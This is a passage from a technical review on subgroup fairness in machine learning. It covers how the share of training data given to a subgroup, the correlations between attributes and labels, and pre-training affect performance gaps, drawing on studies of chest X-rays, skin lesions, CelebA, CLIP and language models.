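|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An even split is no worse for the population than copying its proportions, and it removes this part of the gap.

The best split depends on σ² and p. If σ² were four times as large in the smaller subgroup, that subgroup's best share would be 40%. If only p changed, from 1 to 0.5, the best share would be 19%, and as p approaches zero the best split approaches the population's own proportions. The fitted values of p ranged from 0.02 to 0.54, so the case for oversampling is often weaker than the example with p = 1 suggests.

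In the experiments, the average loss was nearly flat over a wide range of splits and rose steeply only near the extremes. In skin lesion classification, for instance, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the training set. The losses of the individual subgroups changed much more, so adjusting the split can often help one subgroup with little increase in the average loss.

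The best share of the training data for a subgroup also depends on how different the subgroups are. In simulations of linear regression, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) found that this share was close to the subgroup's weight in the objective when the subgroups followed similar rules, and moved toward one half as the rules diverged.

A different goal leads to a different split. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, asked what it would take to close the gap. In their model, each subgroup has one input, its own threshold and label noise with standard deviation s. The expected gap is

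√(2/π) × (s₀/√n₀ − s₁/√n₁),

which is zero when n₀/n₁ = s₀²/s₁². A subgroup with twice the noise needs four times as many examples. This fits Claucich and colleagues' finding that an even split is not always best when one subgroup has a harder task. But the formula covers only errors in estimating the thresholds, not those that the noise causes directly.

### Eleven allocations on four datasets

The scaling law describes how performance on a subgroup changes with the amount of data from that subgroup, but it does not explain why more data helps some subgroups and not others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, first posted in December 2025, Alloula and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing many attributes within the same datasets.

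The researchers trained networks to recognize even digits in MNIST, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, malignant skin lesions in HAM10000 and toxic online comments in Civil Comments. They first trained a network for each task on a random part of the data. They then fine-tuned it on sets of constant size in which one subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Three base networks and three random draws of the data gave nine runs for each of the 11 shares.

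They measured sensitivity by fitting a straight line to each subgroup's performance against its share of the fine-tuning data, then averaging the two slopes. The table shows the fitted change in performance as the share rises from 0% to 100%, when all of the network's weights were fine-tuned.

| Data | Attribute | Difference in base rates (points) | Rise in balanced accuracy (points) | Fall in loss |
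|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | View (frontal or lateral) | 10 | 3.4 | 0.027 |
| | Scanner (portable or fixed) | 24 | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| | Support devices | 22 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| | Age | 12 | 0.9 | 0.006 |
| | Sex | 5 | 0.4 | 0.003 |
| | Race | 8 | −0.3 | 0.002 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 10 | 12.9 | 0.230 |
| | Location on the body | 1 | 8.2 | 0.173 |
| | Sex | 11 | 5.8 | 0.090 |
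| | Age | 19 | 4.9 | 0.157 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 15 | 9.4 | 0.243 |
| | Mention of race | 16 | 3.7 | 0.146 |
| | Mention of religion | 2 | 3.1 | 0.048 |
| | Mention of gender | 5 | 2.3 | 0.034 |
| | Year of the comment | 0 | 1.3 | 0.022 |

Changing how much of the fine-tuning data came from a subgroup changed accuracy on that subgroup by anywhere from zero to almost 13 points. A network fine-tuned only on X-rays of men was about as accurate for women as one fine-tuned only on X-rays of women. By contrast, leaving out the skin images from one source made the network much less accurate on images from that source.

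The effects were much smaller when only the last layer was fine-tuned, and balanced accuracy rose by at most 2.0 points, for subgroups defined by the source of the skin image. Under both methods, part of the benefit came from the first few examples. The loss changed on average about twice as fast at the ends of the range (0–10% and 90–100%) as over the whole range, a pattern that diminishing returns would produce.

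As a check, the researchers split each dataset at random. Such a split has no real subgroups, so its slope should be zero. It was zero for chest X-rays, but −1.0 points for skin lesions and +0.8 points for comments. Changes of about one point in those two datasets, including the result for the year of the comment, may therefore be noise.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some subgroups gain more from their own data: they were rare in the earlier training data, the base network did badly on them, or their labels are imbalanced. They conclude that none of these works consistently, but the second has more support than this suggests. Subgroups on which the base network was less accurate gained significantly more for comments (a correlation of 0.93) and chest X-rays (0.52). The exception was skin lesions (0.06), where there were only ten subgroups to compare.

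### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose latent separation as the explanation. This is the distance between the two subgroups' representations among examples with the same label. If a network represents diseased lungs in the same way for men and women, what it learns from men also applies to women. If it represents frontal and lateral views of the same disease differently, it needs examples of both.

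Perfect overlap is the invariance condition that guarantees equal error rates. The paper proves a related result for fine-tuning only the last layer. Suppose the total variation distance between the subgroups' representations is at most ε for each label. For any two last layers trained on the same representation, the difference in a subgroup's balanced accuracy is then at most

2ε + the difference in overall balanced accuracy.

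The proof has three steps:

1. For a given label, the representations in the whole test set are a mixture of those in the two subgroups. If the subgroups are within ε of each other, each is also within ε of the mixture.
2. A classifier's accuracy on examples with that label is the probability that their representations fall in the region where it predicts the label. Its accuracy on a subgroup is therefore within ε of its accuracy on everyone.
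3. This is true of both classifiers. Their accuracies on the subgroup can differ by ε for the first classifier, ε for the second, and whatever separates their overall accuracies.

If ε is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.2 points, no reallocation can change a subgroup's accuracy by more than 10.2 points. In the experiments, overall accuracy hardly changed with the allocation, so ε accounts for most of the bound.

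The proof shows that subgroups with similar representations must improve or get worse together, whatever the change in the training data. It doesn't depend on the two training sets differing in allocation, and would also hold if they differed in their labels, size or base rates.

In the clearest test, the researchers colored handwritten digits red or green and trained a small network to tell even from odd. They compared two attributes, color and whether the digit was below five. Both had equal base rates, equal shares in the earlier training data and equal accuracy under the base network, so none of the usual explanations would predict a difference. The network's representations separated low digits from high ones but not red from green. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on red and green digits barely changed with their share of the fine-tuning data, while accuracy on low or high digits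 fell sharply as their share shrank.

This makes sense, since a network can ignore color when classifying a 7 as odd or even but has to recognize the 7. If the fine-tuning data contains few high digits, the network gets little training in recognizing them.

Separation also predicted sensitivity in the real datasets. With full fine-tuning or training from scratch, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the distance measure. Image attributes, such as the view or the source, generally separated the representations more than demographic attributes did.

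### Choosing what to balance in a foundation model

Separation can be measured before fine-tuning, so it could help a hospital decide which data to collect. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two large networks, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pre-trained on more than a million images. They passed MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays through each network and trained a final layer on 16,000 of the resulting representations.

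In both networks, imaging attributes such as view and procedure separated the representations most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers therefore predicted that balancing by view or procedure would help more than balancing by sex or race, and it did. An even split by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

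Low-rank adaptation of CheXagent gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.78 between separation and sensitivity. Balancing by view again gave a gain of about 3 points, but this was relative to a fine-tuning set with no images of the subgroup. A hospital that already has some images from each view should expect a smaller gain.

### Does the correlation predict which subgroups respond?

The paper tests label imbalance within each subgroup, but not the difference in base rates between subgroups. It does not report the following rank correlations, which are calculated from its tables. They compare the difference in base rates with the fall in loss under full fine-tuning, excluding the random splits.

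| Data | Number of attributes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 5 | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 10 | about 0.8 |
| Skin lesions | 4 | −0.6 |

In Civil Comments, accuracy was most sensitive to a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data for race and sexual orientation, the two attributes with the largest differences in base rates. The skin data don't fit this pattern, because accuracy rose by 8.2 points as a location's share grew even though malignant lesions were about equally common on the trunk and on the arms and legs. Support devices in chest X-rays don't fit it either, since base rates differed by 22 points but accuracy rose by only 1.0 point.

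The samples are too small to answer the question. With five attributes, a rank correlation of 0.8 is not statistically significant. The ten X-ray attributes also overlap, because very ill patients are more likely to have support devices, to lie down for the X-ray and to need a portable scanner.

A difference in base rates can also create sensitivity without the network learning anything about the subgroup. As the share of fine-tuning comments that mention sexual orientation rises from 0% to 100%, the share that are toxic rises from 11% to 26%. The network can adapt by raising all its scores, which lowers the loss on comments that mention sexual orientation but does not help separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

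That seems to be what happened when only the last layer could change. The loss fell by 0.026 for sexual orientation and 0.022 for race, but the area under the ROC curve, which such shifts don't affect, rose by no more than 0.002. A classifier with no other information would have an extra loss of 0.087 if it assumed a toxic share of 11% when the true share was 26%. The change in the label mix is easily large enough to explain the result.

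With full fine-tuning, however, the area under the curve rose by 0.089 for sexual orientation and 0.041 for race, so the network did become better at ranking these comments. Both attributes also have large differences in base rates, but the same is true of support devices, where the rise was only 0.006.

These results, together with those for the digits and the photographs of animals and vehicles, show that a correlation between the subgroup attribute and the label is neither necessary nor sufficient for a subgroup to benefit from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. The correlation probably contributes to the benefit in some datasets, partly through the mix of labels.

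### How strong is the evidence for latent separation?

The bound rules out nothing once ε reaches 0.5, because 2ε is then at least 100 points. It also requires the distance between the full representations, which is very hard to estimate when they have about a thousand dimensions. Alloula and colleagues instead measure the distance along each dimension and take the average, which is never larger than the full distance and can be much smaller. Suppose two subgroups differ slightly in each of 1,024 independent, normally distributed dimensions, with a total variation distance of 0.05 in each. The distance between the full representations is then about 0.96. The average would give a bound of 10 points, but the correct bound is about 192 points, which rules out nothing.

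The average can still be a useful predictor, but it is noisy in small samples. The skin lesion test set had 1,000 images, of which 175 were malignant, and the smallest group had only 60. Even random splits of these images had distances above 0.25.

A correlation between separation and sensitivity also does not show whether one causes the other. To test this, the researchers trained a chest X-ray network with a penalty that pulled together the average representations of frontal and lateral images with the same label. They then measured the effect on five attributes with high separation.

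| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Rise in subgroup accuracy with share | 1.0 point | 0.0 points |
| Overall accuracy | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Sensitivity disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts, but overall accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The penalized network may have become insensitive because it lost information useful for the task, including information it could have learned from a subgroup's own examples. The theorem cannot explain the result either, since its bound is uninformative at distances of both 0.995 and 0.87. These distances are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where most of the calculated chest X-ray bounds are below 0.25. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

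Most of the experiments also start from a network already trained on the same task with both subgroups, so a network fine-tuned with a 0% share of a subgroup has usually seen that subgroup before. This is one reason many of the effects are small. Loss slopes were about ten times as steep in networks trained from scratch as in last-layer fine-tuning. The two tests on foundation models are closer to ordinary practice, but both used chest X-rays.

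### A large gap is not always one that more data can close

Sensitivity to allocation says how much a subgroup's performance changes with its share. It does not say how large the gap is. Under the scaling law, the gap between subgroups A and B is

(δ_A − δ_B) + (τ_A² − τ_B²) n^(−q) + (σ_A² n_A^(−p) − σ_B² n_B^(−p)),

if both have the same p and q. Only the last part depends on how a set of fixed size is split. A difference in δ can produce a large gap that no split affects, short of making the better-off subgroup worse.

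Borza and colleagues, for example, trained boosted decision trees on census data to predict high incomes, and varied each group's share of the data from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. There were large gaps by race, age and sex, but changing the shares made little difference except at the extremes. Using deeper trees and more of them generally narrowed the gaps and, up to a point, also improved overall performance. Much of the gap was bias, in Chen and colleagues' terms.

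Changing the data or the model may not fix some performance gaps on chest X-rays. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-50 on training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women. They used two public datasets, CheXpert and the NIH's ChestX-ray8, with one image per patient. In the NIH data, the network detected a collapsed lung better in men than in women even when all its training images were of women. In CheXpert, the gap was reversed.

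To find the source, Weng and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on images from the other. A large sex gap for collapsed lungs appeared only on NIH images, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The cause therefore probably lies in those images or their labels, and a different mix of training data would not remove the gap.

For the digits, by contrast, the base network was equally accurate on the low and high halves, yet accuracy on either half after fine-tuning depended strongly on its share of the fine-tuning examples. A team that checked only for existing gaps could discard half of those examples without expecting accuracy to fall.

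A gap can also shrink because the better-off subgroup gets worse. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that removing women's faces from the training data of a face detector made it worse at finding women but narrowed the gap between the sexes. Removing men's faces widened the gap. This suggests the detector was better at finding women to begin with.

### When the extra examples come from somewhere else

In these experiments, the added examples mostly came from the same source as the rest. But a hospital that has used all its own records has to get more from another hospital, whose patients, equipment and base rates may differ.

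Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. Accuracy for a racial group did not reliably rise when the group's share of the training data rose. It also did not reliably rise when the researchers added only members of that group and added more of them, or when the two hospitals' patients were more similar.

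For Black patients, the best choice of additional hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Some of this spread is chance, because some groups are small. At one of the hospitals, a test set of 400 patients would include only about 20 in the group "Other". The results also combine the effect of the group's larger share of the training data with the effect of adding a different source, so they don't show that a group's own data are useless.

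Accuracy did track the mismatch between the share of a group that the model predicted to be positive and the share that was positive. Part of this relation is arithmetic. The mismatch is the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, divided by the size of the group, and the error rate is their sum divided by the same size. The mismatch therefore can never exceed the error rate.

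But a difference in base rates is also a plausible cause. If the outcome is much more common at the second hospital, its records can lead the model to predict too many positives at the first. Rolf and colleagues found a similar problem in a collection of skin images. One study's 7,401 images were all benign, and they made up 44% of the 16,965 training images. Removing them raised the area under the ROC curve on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

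## Does removing the correlation from the fine-tuning data close the gap?

Removing the correlation usually narrows the gap and sometimes nearly closes it. How well it works depends on what the network learned in pre-training, and on how the label, the attribute and the input influence one another.

### How joint balancing works

Joint balancing gives every example with label y and attribute value a the weight

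P(Y = y) × P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a).

The numerator is the share of the data the cell would have if label and attribute were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. The table applies the weights to the X-ray set in which 80% of the images come from the portable scanner.

| Cell | Images | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, disease | 640 | 54.4% | 64% | 0.85 | 544 |
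| Portable, no disease | 160 | 25.6% | 16% | 1.6 | 256 |
| Fixed, disease | 40 | 13.6% | 4% | 3.4 | 136 |
| Fixed, no disease | 160 | 6.4% | 16% | 0.4 | 64 |

Reweighting gives both scanners a base rate of 68% without changing the scanner mix or the overall disease rate. A common variant gives all four cells equal weight, which also removes the correlation but splits the data evenly between scanners and sets the disease rate to 50%. Neither version helps if a cell is empty, because it has no images to weight. Researchers can apply the weights to the loss, repeat examples from rare cells or discard examples from common ones, and networks may respond differently to each method.

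In the simple Gaussian model, joint balancing closes the gap because it reduces the attribute's evidence L to zero. But the classifier in that model has no pre-training, the label produces the core feature, and only one attribute matters. Any of these assumptions may fail for a fine-tuned network.

### Does bias from pre-training survive?

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, gave the same fine-tuning data to networks with different pre-training. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, which gave it strong sex-related features. Three control networks learned to recognize hats, bangs or chubby faces instead. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 1,024 images to recognize one of 11 other traits. (CelebA calls these traits attributes, but here they are the labels, and sex is the attribute.)

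Bias here means the difference in false-positive rates between women and men. The gender-trained network was more biased than the most biased control on four of the 11 traits (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

Inherited bias was more likely when sex and the trait were more strongly correlated in the fine-tuning data, and when the trait was harder to see than sex. To measure relative visibility, the researchers trained a network on images in which sex and the trait always went together, then tested which of the two it had learned. Both effects were statistically significant in a regression on 22 cases, but the confidence intervals were wide (0.53 to 3.85 for the correlation and 0.27 to 2.34 for visibility).

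More fine-tuning data weakened the influence of pre-training. The gender-trained and control networks had similar gaps after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with sex. A network trained from scratch was less biased than either but much less accurate when images were scarce.

More fine-tuning data does not always weaken the influence. The researchers selected images from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, in which the objects strongly predicted the person's sex. With these images, the difference between the two networks grew when the fine-tuning set went from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They suggest that the correlation was so useful for the task that the network kept relying on it despite the extra data.

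### Offsetting inherited bias, and why balance may not be the best setting

Wang and Russakovsky next changed the correlation in the fine-tuning data but kept the test set the same. In the test set, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The data contained equal numbers of men and women, so a share of 50% would mean no correlation. The table shows results for MoCo, a network pre-trained on unlabeled photographs. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, and the gap is the false-positive rate for men minus the rate for women.

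| Women's share of people with the trait in fine-tuning | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted images | Gap, reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test set) | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.892 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Choosing new images to reach 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without lowering AUC. Reweighting the existing images also helped, but less. Some loss of AUC is expected here because sex still predicts the trait in the test set.

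The researchers recommend sometimes correcting more than the test set alone would suggest. The simple Gaussian model shows why this could even mean reversing the correlation. Suppose pre-training leaves a bias toward the attribute of 0.4 on the log-odds scale, in addition to the L from the fine-tuning data. Balancing the data makes L zero, but the bias of 0.4 remains. To cancel it, L must be −0.4, which requires the attribute and label to agree in only 40% of the fine-tuning examples.

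For bags under the eyes, however, the gap had almost disappeared at 40%, short of exact balance. If the trend continued linearly, the gap would reach zero at about 42% and reverse by 50%. Something other than the correlation, such as a difference in how the trait looks in men and women, probably also affected the false-positive rates. Exact balance is therefore a sensible starting point, but finding the setting with the smallest gap requires testing. Wang and Russakovsky chose the best settings after trying 11, so a team using their method would need separate validation data with attribute labels to choose its own.

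### Frozen layers and missing examples

Earlier work had reached a gloomier conclusion. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that bias could survive fine-tuning on balanced data, and they explain one mechanism with logistic regression. Each training example x changes the weights by a multiple of

(predicted probability − label) × x.

The change in the weights always points along the input x, so fine-tuning cannot alter them in any direction perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs. If the classifier learned to respond to such a direction during pre-training, fine-tuning leaves that response unchanged, even on carefully balanced data.

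To test this in networks, they added a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet, the large photo collection used for pre-training. After fine-tuning on images without squares, adding a square still caused errors on a range of new tasks. The effect was strongest when only the last layer was trained. They then added squares to the fine-tuning images at random, so that the square was uncorrelated with the label. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning but not when the earlier layers were frozen.

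Wang and Russakovsky think frozen layers explain why their own results were more optimistic. Frozen layers cannot be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also found bias that survived full fine-tuning. They pre-trained a network to tell old faces from young ones in a CelebA sample where 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 images, 2,500 from each cell, and it still relied on sex more than a network with unbiased pre-training did.

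This is more than twice as many images as it took for inherited bias to fade in the other study. One possible reason is that the pre-training tasks differed. A network trained to recognize sex has features that encode it, but has not learned to use them to predict the new label. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to use sex to predict age, and was then fine-tuned on the same task. Neither study varied the pre-training task alone, so this explanation is a guess.

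In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that balancing the data late in training affects two kinds of bias very differently. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, on a billion image-caption pairs each. For some versions, they used balanced data only in the last 10% of training.

A short final round of balanced training largely corrected a general tendency to prefer "man" over "woman" for images that gave no evidence of either. But associations between sex and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. Of these two biases, only the associations with occupation are attribute-label correlations, so a short final round is likely to leave much of the correlation in place. The associations were measured by comparing predictions for men and women, so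 the results do not directly give error rates.

*From Global to Local* (2025), a later study of CLIP, found no consistent transfer of social bias to downstream tasks. It attributes this to the frozen language models the adapted networks had to work with. With enough training, different networks converged on similar representations, and the differences in their pre-training mattered less.

### Do language models behave the same way?

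Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns. Before fine-tuning, they added noise to the model's word representations, removed gender information from them, or replaced all the weights with random ones. None of these changes made much difference to the gender gaps after fine-tuning. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the surgeon was a man.

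The share of women in an occupation predicted the gap much better than the associations in the pre-trained model did. A 10% rise in that share was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates. Balancing the biographies barely helped, though this correlation suggests it should have. When the researchers discarded biographies to even out the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the new gaps correlated at 0.94 with the old ones.

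This conflicts with Orgad and colleagues' result, also for RoBERTa, that balancing cut the correlation between the gap and the original share of women from 0.76 to 0.32. If the new gaps had correlated with the old ones at 0.94, the correlation with the share of women could not have fallen below about 0.49. The pronouns may explain the difference. Orgad and colleagues' starting figure of 0.76 comes from biographies that included names and pronouns, so balancing made a very clear clue to gender less useful for predicting the label. Steed and colleagues had already deleted that clue, leaving subtler differences in how the biographies of men and women read.

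*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated the experiment with BERT. Resampling again left the gaps unchanged, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise. Deleting the 75 words whose representations were closest to "he" and "she" narrowed the gap in every occupation. Other studies of gendered words found smaller effects, so this result should be replicated too.

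Deleting every mention of a term can also backfire, for the same reason as the missing yellow squares. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned a given identity term from a toxicity dataset. This eliminated the correlation between the term and toxicity in the data, but the pre-trained model still treated the word "gay" alone as toxic. They suspect it learned this from hostile uses of the word on the web. A model without pre-training lost its bias in the same test. Harmless comments containing the term could help correct the pre-trained model's association, but the deletion removed those too.

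Correcting the pre-trained model before fine-tuning also appears to help. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) reported that the benefits of reducing bias before fine-tuning carried over to later tasks. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained the larger models Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. The models then made fairer predictions about credit, employment and income in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. Combining this step with changes to the fine-tuning data helped further.

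Prompting can correct less because it doesn't change the model's weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested how four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters matched pronouns to occupations. The models' gender bias for each occupation before prompting correlated with their bias afterward at 0.94 or more, and at 0.90 or more when the prompt included balanced or counter-stereotypical examples. The bias could still become much smaller, as when a plain prompt reduced the largest Llama model's average bias from 22% to 10%.

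Two other studies suggest that the fine-tuning data matter, but not equally for every model or task. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) found that the direction of gender bias in Bengali sentiment classifiers could change with the fine-tuning dataset. The bias was easier to shift in a model pre-trained specifically on Bengali than in a multilingual one. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on synthetic tasks in which 10% or 90% of the data was spurious. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%. Methods that learn from preferences between answers were relatively robust in mathematics, but no method was best on every task.

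### Four causal structures, four outcomes

Balanced data can leave a gap even without any inherited bias. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* explains when this happens using causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. The researchers built a dataset for each of four graphs. The table shows how well networks did on test data that lacked the correlation. The last column measures how far the classifier was from equalized odds, where zero is ideal.

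| Structure | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes the core feature | Correlated | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.54 |
| | Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.02 |
| Text causes the label | Only labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.54 |
| | Jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.06 |
| Second attribute | Jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.09 |
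| Entangled feature | Jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

In the first graph, the label causes the core feature and the attribute causes the spurious one. A hidden factor, such as how ill a patient is on arrival, influences both the label and the attribute, which makes them correlated.

The researchers imitated this with the handwritten digits of MNIST. The label was whether the digit was low or high, and a band of red or blue noise across the top showed the attribute. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. After balancing, a new classifier trained on the network's last hidden layer could predict the color no better than chance.

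Balancing works here for the following reasons:

1. It makes the attribute independent of the label. The core feature depends only on the label, so the attribute is now independent of both together.
2. The spurious feature depends only on the attribute, so it too says nothing about the label. The best classifier uses only the core feature.
3. Among examples with the same label, the core feature has the same distribution in both subgroups. This is the condition that guarantees equal error rates.

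In the second graph, the core feature causes the label instead of the reverse. For example, the text of a product review influences whether readers vote it helpful. A hidden factor influences both the votes and the attribute.

Balancing can create a new correlation. Suppose half of all reviews appear in a section whose readers vote generously, and half in a section with strict readers. Each section starts with equal numbers of clear and unclear reviews.

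| | Generous section | Strict section |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reviews voted helpful, original data | 90% | 60% |
| Unclear reviews voted helpful, original data | 40% | 10% |
| Share of reviews that are clear, original data | 50% | 50% |
| Share of reviews that are clear, after joint balancing | 42% | 58% |
| Clear reviews voted helpful, after joint balancing | 83% | 74% |

Helpful votes are common in the generous section, so joint balancing gives less weight to the reviews there that received them. Most of those reviews are clear, so the balancing creates a correlation between clarity and section that did not exist before. Among equally clear reviews, the section still helps predict the vote, so the best classifier would use it.

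The researchers tested BERT on Amazon reviews, with artificial endings on common words as the spurious feature. Joint balancing nearly removed the equalized-odds gap. They also report a large drop in accuracy on data like the training data, from 65.8% with only the labels balanced to 57.4% with joint balancing. But the model trained with only the labels balanced could use the correlation, and it was the less accurate of the two once the correlation was gone.

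A fairer comparison is with another method that removes reliance on the attribute, penalizing differences between the two subgroups' predictions. The researchers found that models trained with this penalty on the original data were more accurate than equally penalized models trained on balanced data, whatever the correlation in the test set. Using both methods together can therefore be worse than using the penalty alone. In the example above, a classifier that judges only clarity would give both sections the same mix of predictions in the original data. After balancing it would not, so the penalty would push it to ignore some of the text's content.

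In the third graph, another attribute is correlated with both the label and the first attribute, and separately affects the input. The researchers added a green cross to the left or right of the digit images. They balanced the label against the color of the noise but not against the position of the cross, so the network could still use the cross to predict the label. Worst-group accuracy was 55.5%, far below the 83.6% without the cross. In X-rays, a network could similarly still rely on chest drains after disease was balanced against scanner.

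Adding the penalty made matters worse, because the network then seemed to rely on the cross alone. Balancing against more attributes does not always solve this. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced CLIP's data against objects such as computers and briefcases as well as occupations. This made the associations between sex and occupation stronger than balancing against occupations alone did, probably because no set of weights could meet all the conditions at once.

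In the fourth graph, the label and attribute jointly produce part of the input, called an entangled feature. The researchers coded both as 0 or 1 and made the noise one color if either was 1 and another color if both were 0. If all four combinations of label and attribute are equally common, the label is 1 for two-thirds of inputs with the first color and 0 for all inputs with the second. A rule that predicts the label from color alone is then right for three of the combinations and always wrong for label 0 with attribute 1, even though label and attribute are independent.

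The trained network had a worst-group accuracy of zero on the test data. Penalizing differences between subgroups with the same label raised this accuracy substantially, because the digit itself was still enough to predict the label.

Real datasets do not come with a causal graph, so the researchers tried to infer one from the results for blond hair in CelebA. They trained networks on 4,096 images, with and without balancing, and tested them on balanced data.

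| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.24 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.13 |
| Balanced data, pre-trained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.11 |
| Original data with penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.00 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but closed only about half of the equalized-odds gap. Pre-training narrowed the gap only slightly more, so a poor representation was probably not the main problem. The penalty equalized the error rates, apparently by making the network miss most blond people of both sexes. This pattern resembles the one in the digits with the green cross, and the researchers suspect a second attribute. That diagnosis is tentative because they found no single attribute in the balanced data that could explain the pattern, although several weak ones might combine to produce it.

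### When another model supplies the labels

Balancing can even do harm if the labels come from a biased model. Liu and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker teacher model learns from labeled data and then labels new examples for a stronger student model. Let ℓ be the share of minority examples in the teacher's data, u their share in the student's data and t their share in the test data. A share of 50% means there is no correlation.

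Their theory covers regression with many examples. Suppose that the student has plenty of teacher-labeled data and represents the two groups very differently from the teacher. The part of the error that comes from the imbalance is then proportional to

teacher: (t − ℓ)²

student: (u − ℓ)².

The table gives these values for a test set with equal groups.

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
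|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If the teacher learned from imbalanced data, balancing only the student's data removes the student's advantage on this part of the error. In regression, predictions are most precise near the average of the training data. The student cannot copy how the teacher's errors differ between groups, so it learns their average. That average is smallest when the student's data have the same group mix as the teacher's. If the two models represent the groups similarly, the best mix for the student can be different.

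Tests on image classification followed the same pattern. The researchers trained only the last layer of five pre-trained networks on Waterbirds and three similar datasets. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data helped. When the teacher had learned from the original data, with a minority share of 5% or less, students gained less over their teachers as the students' data became more balanced. This was true of both average and worst-group accuracy.

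Collecting balanced labels for the teacher would address the cause, but those labels may not exist. Liu and colleagues instead retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the teacher less. This method needs no attribute labels. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training. When the teacher's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, the confident examples included fewer from the minority group, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's.

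## What can reweighting, subsampling and last-layer retraining do with the data at hand?

With reliable attribute labels, several methods raise accuracy on the worst cell of Waterbirds and CelebA to about 90%, but they usually lower average accuracy by two to four points. Results are less dependable without such labels. Two methods designed to produce the same balance between cells can also give very different results in a large network.

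### Why weighting and discarding differ

Upweighting multiplies the loss on examples from rare cells. Subsampling discards examples from the common cells until every cell is as small as the smallest. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two are equivalent with unlimited data. Each cell contributes its share of the data times its average loss to the overall loss. Upweighting by the inverse of that share therefore gives every cell the same influence, as subsampling to equal sizes does.

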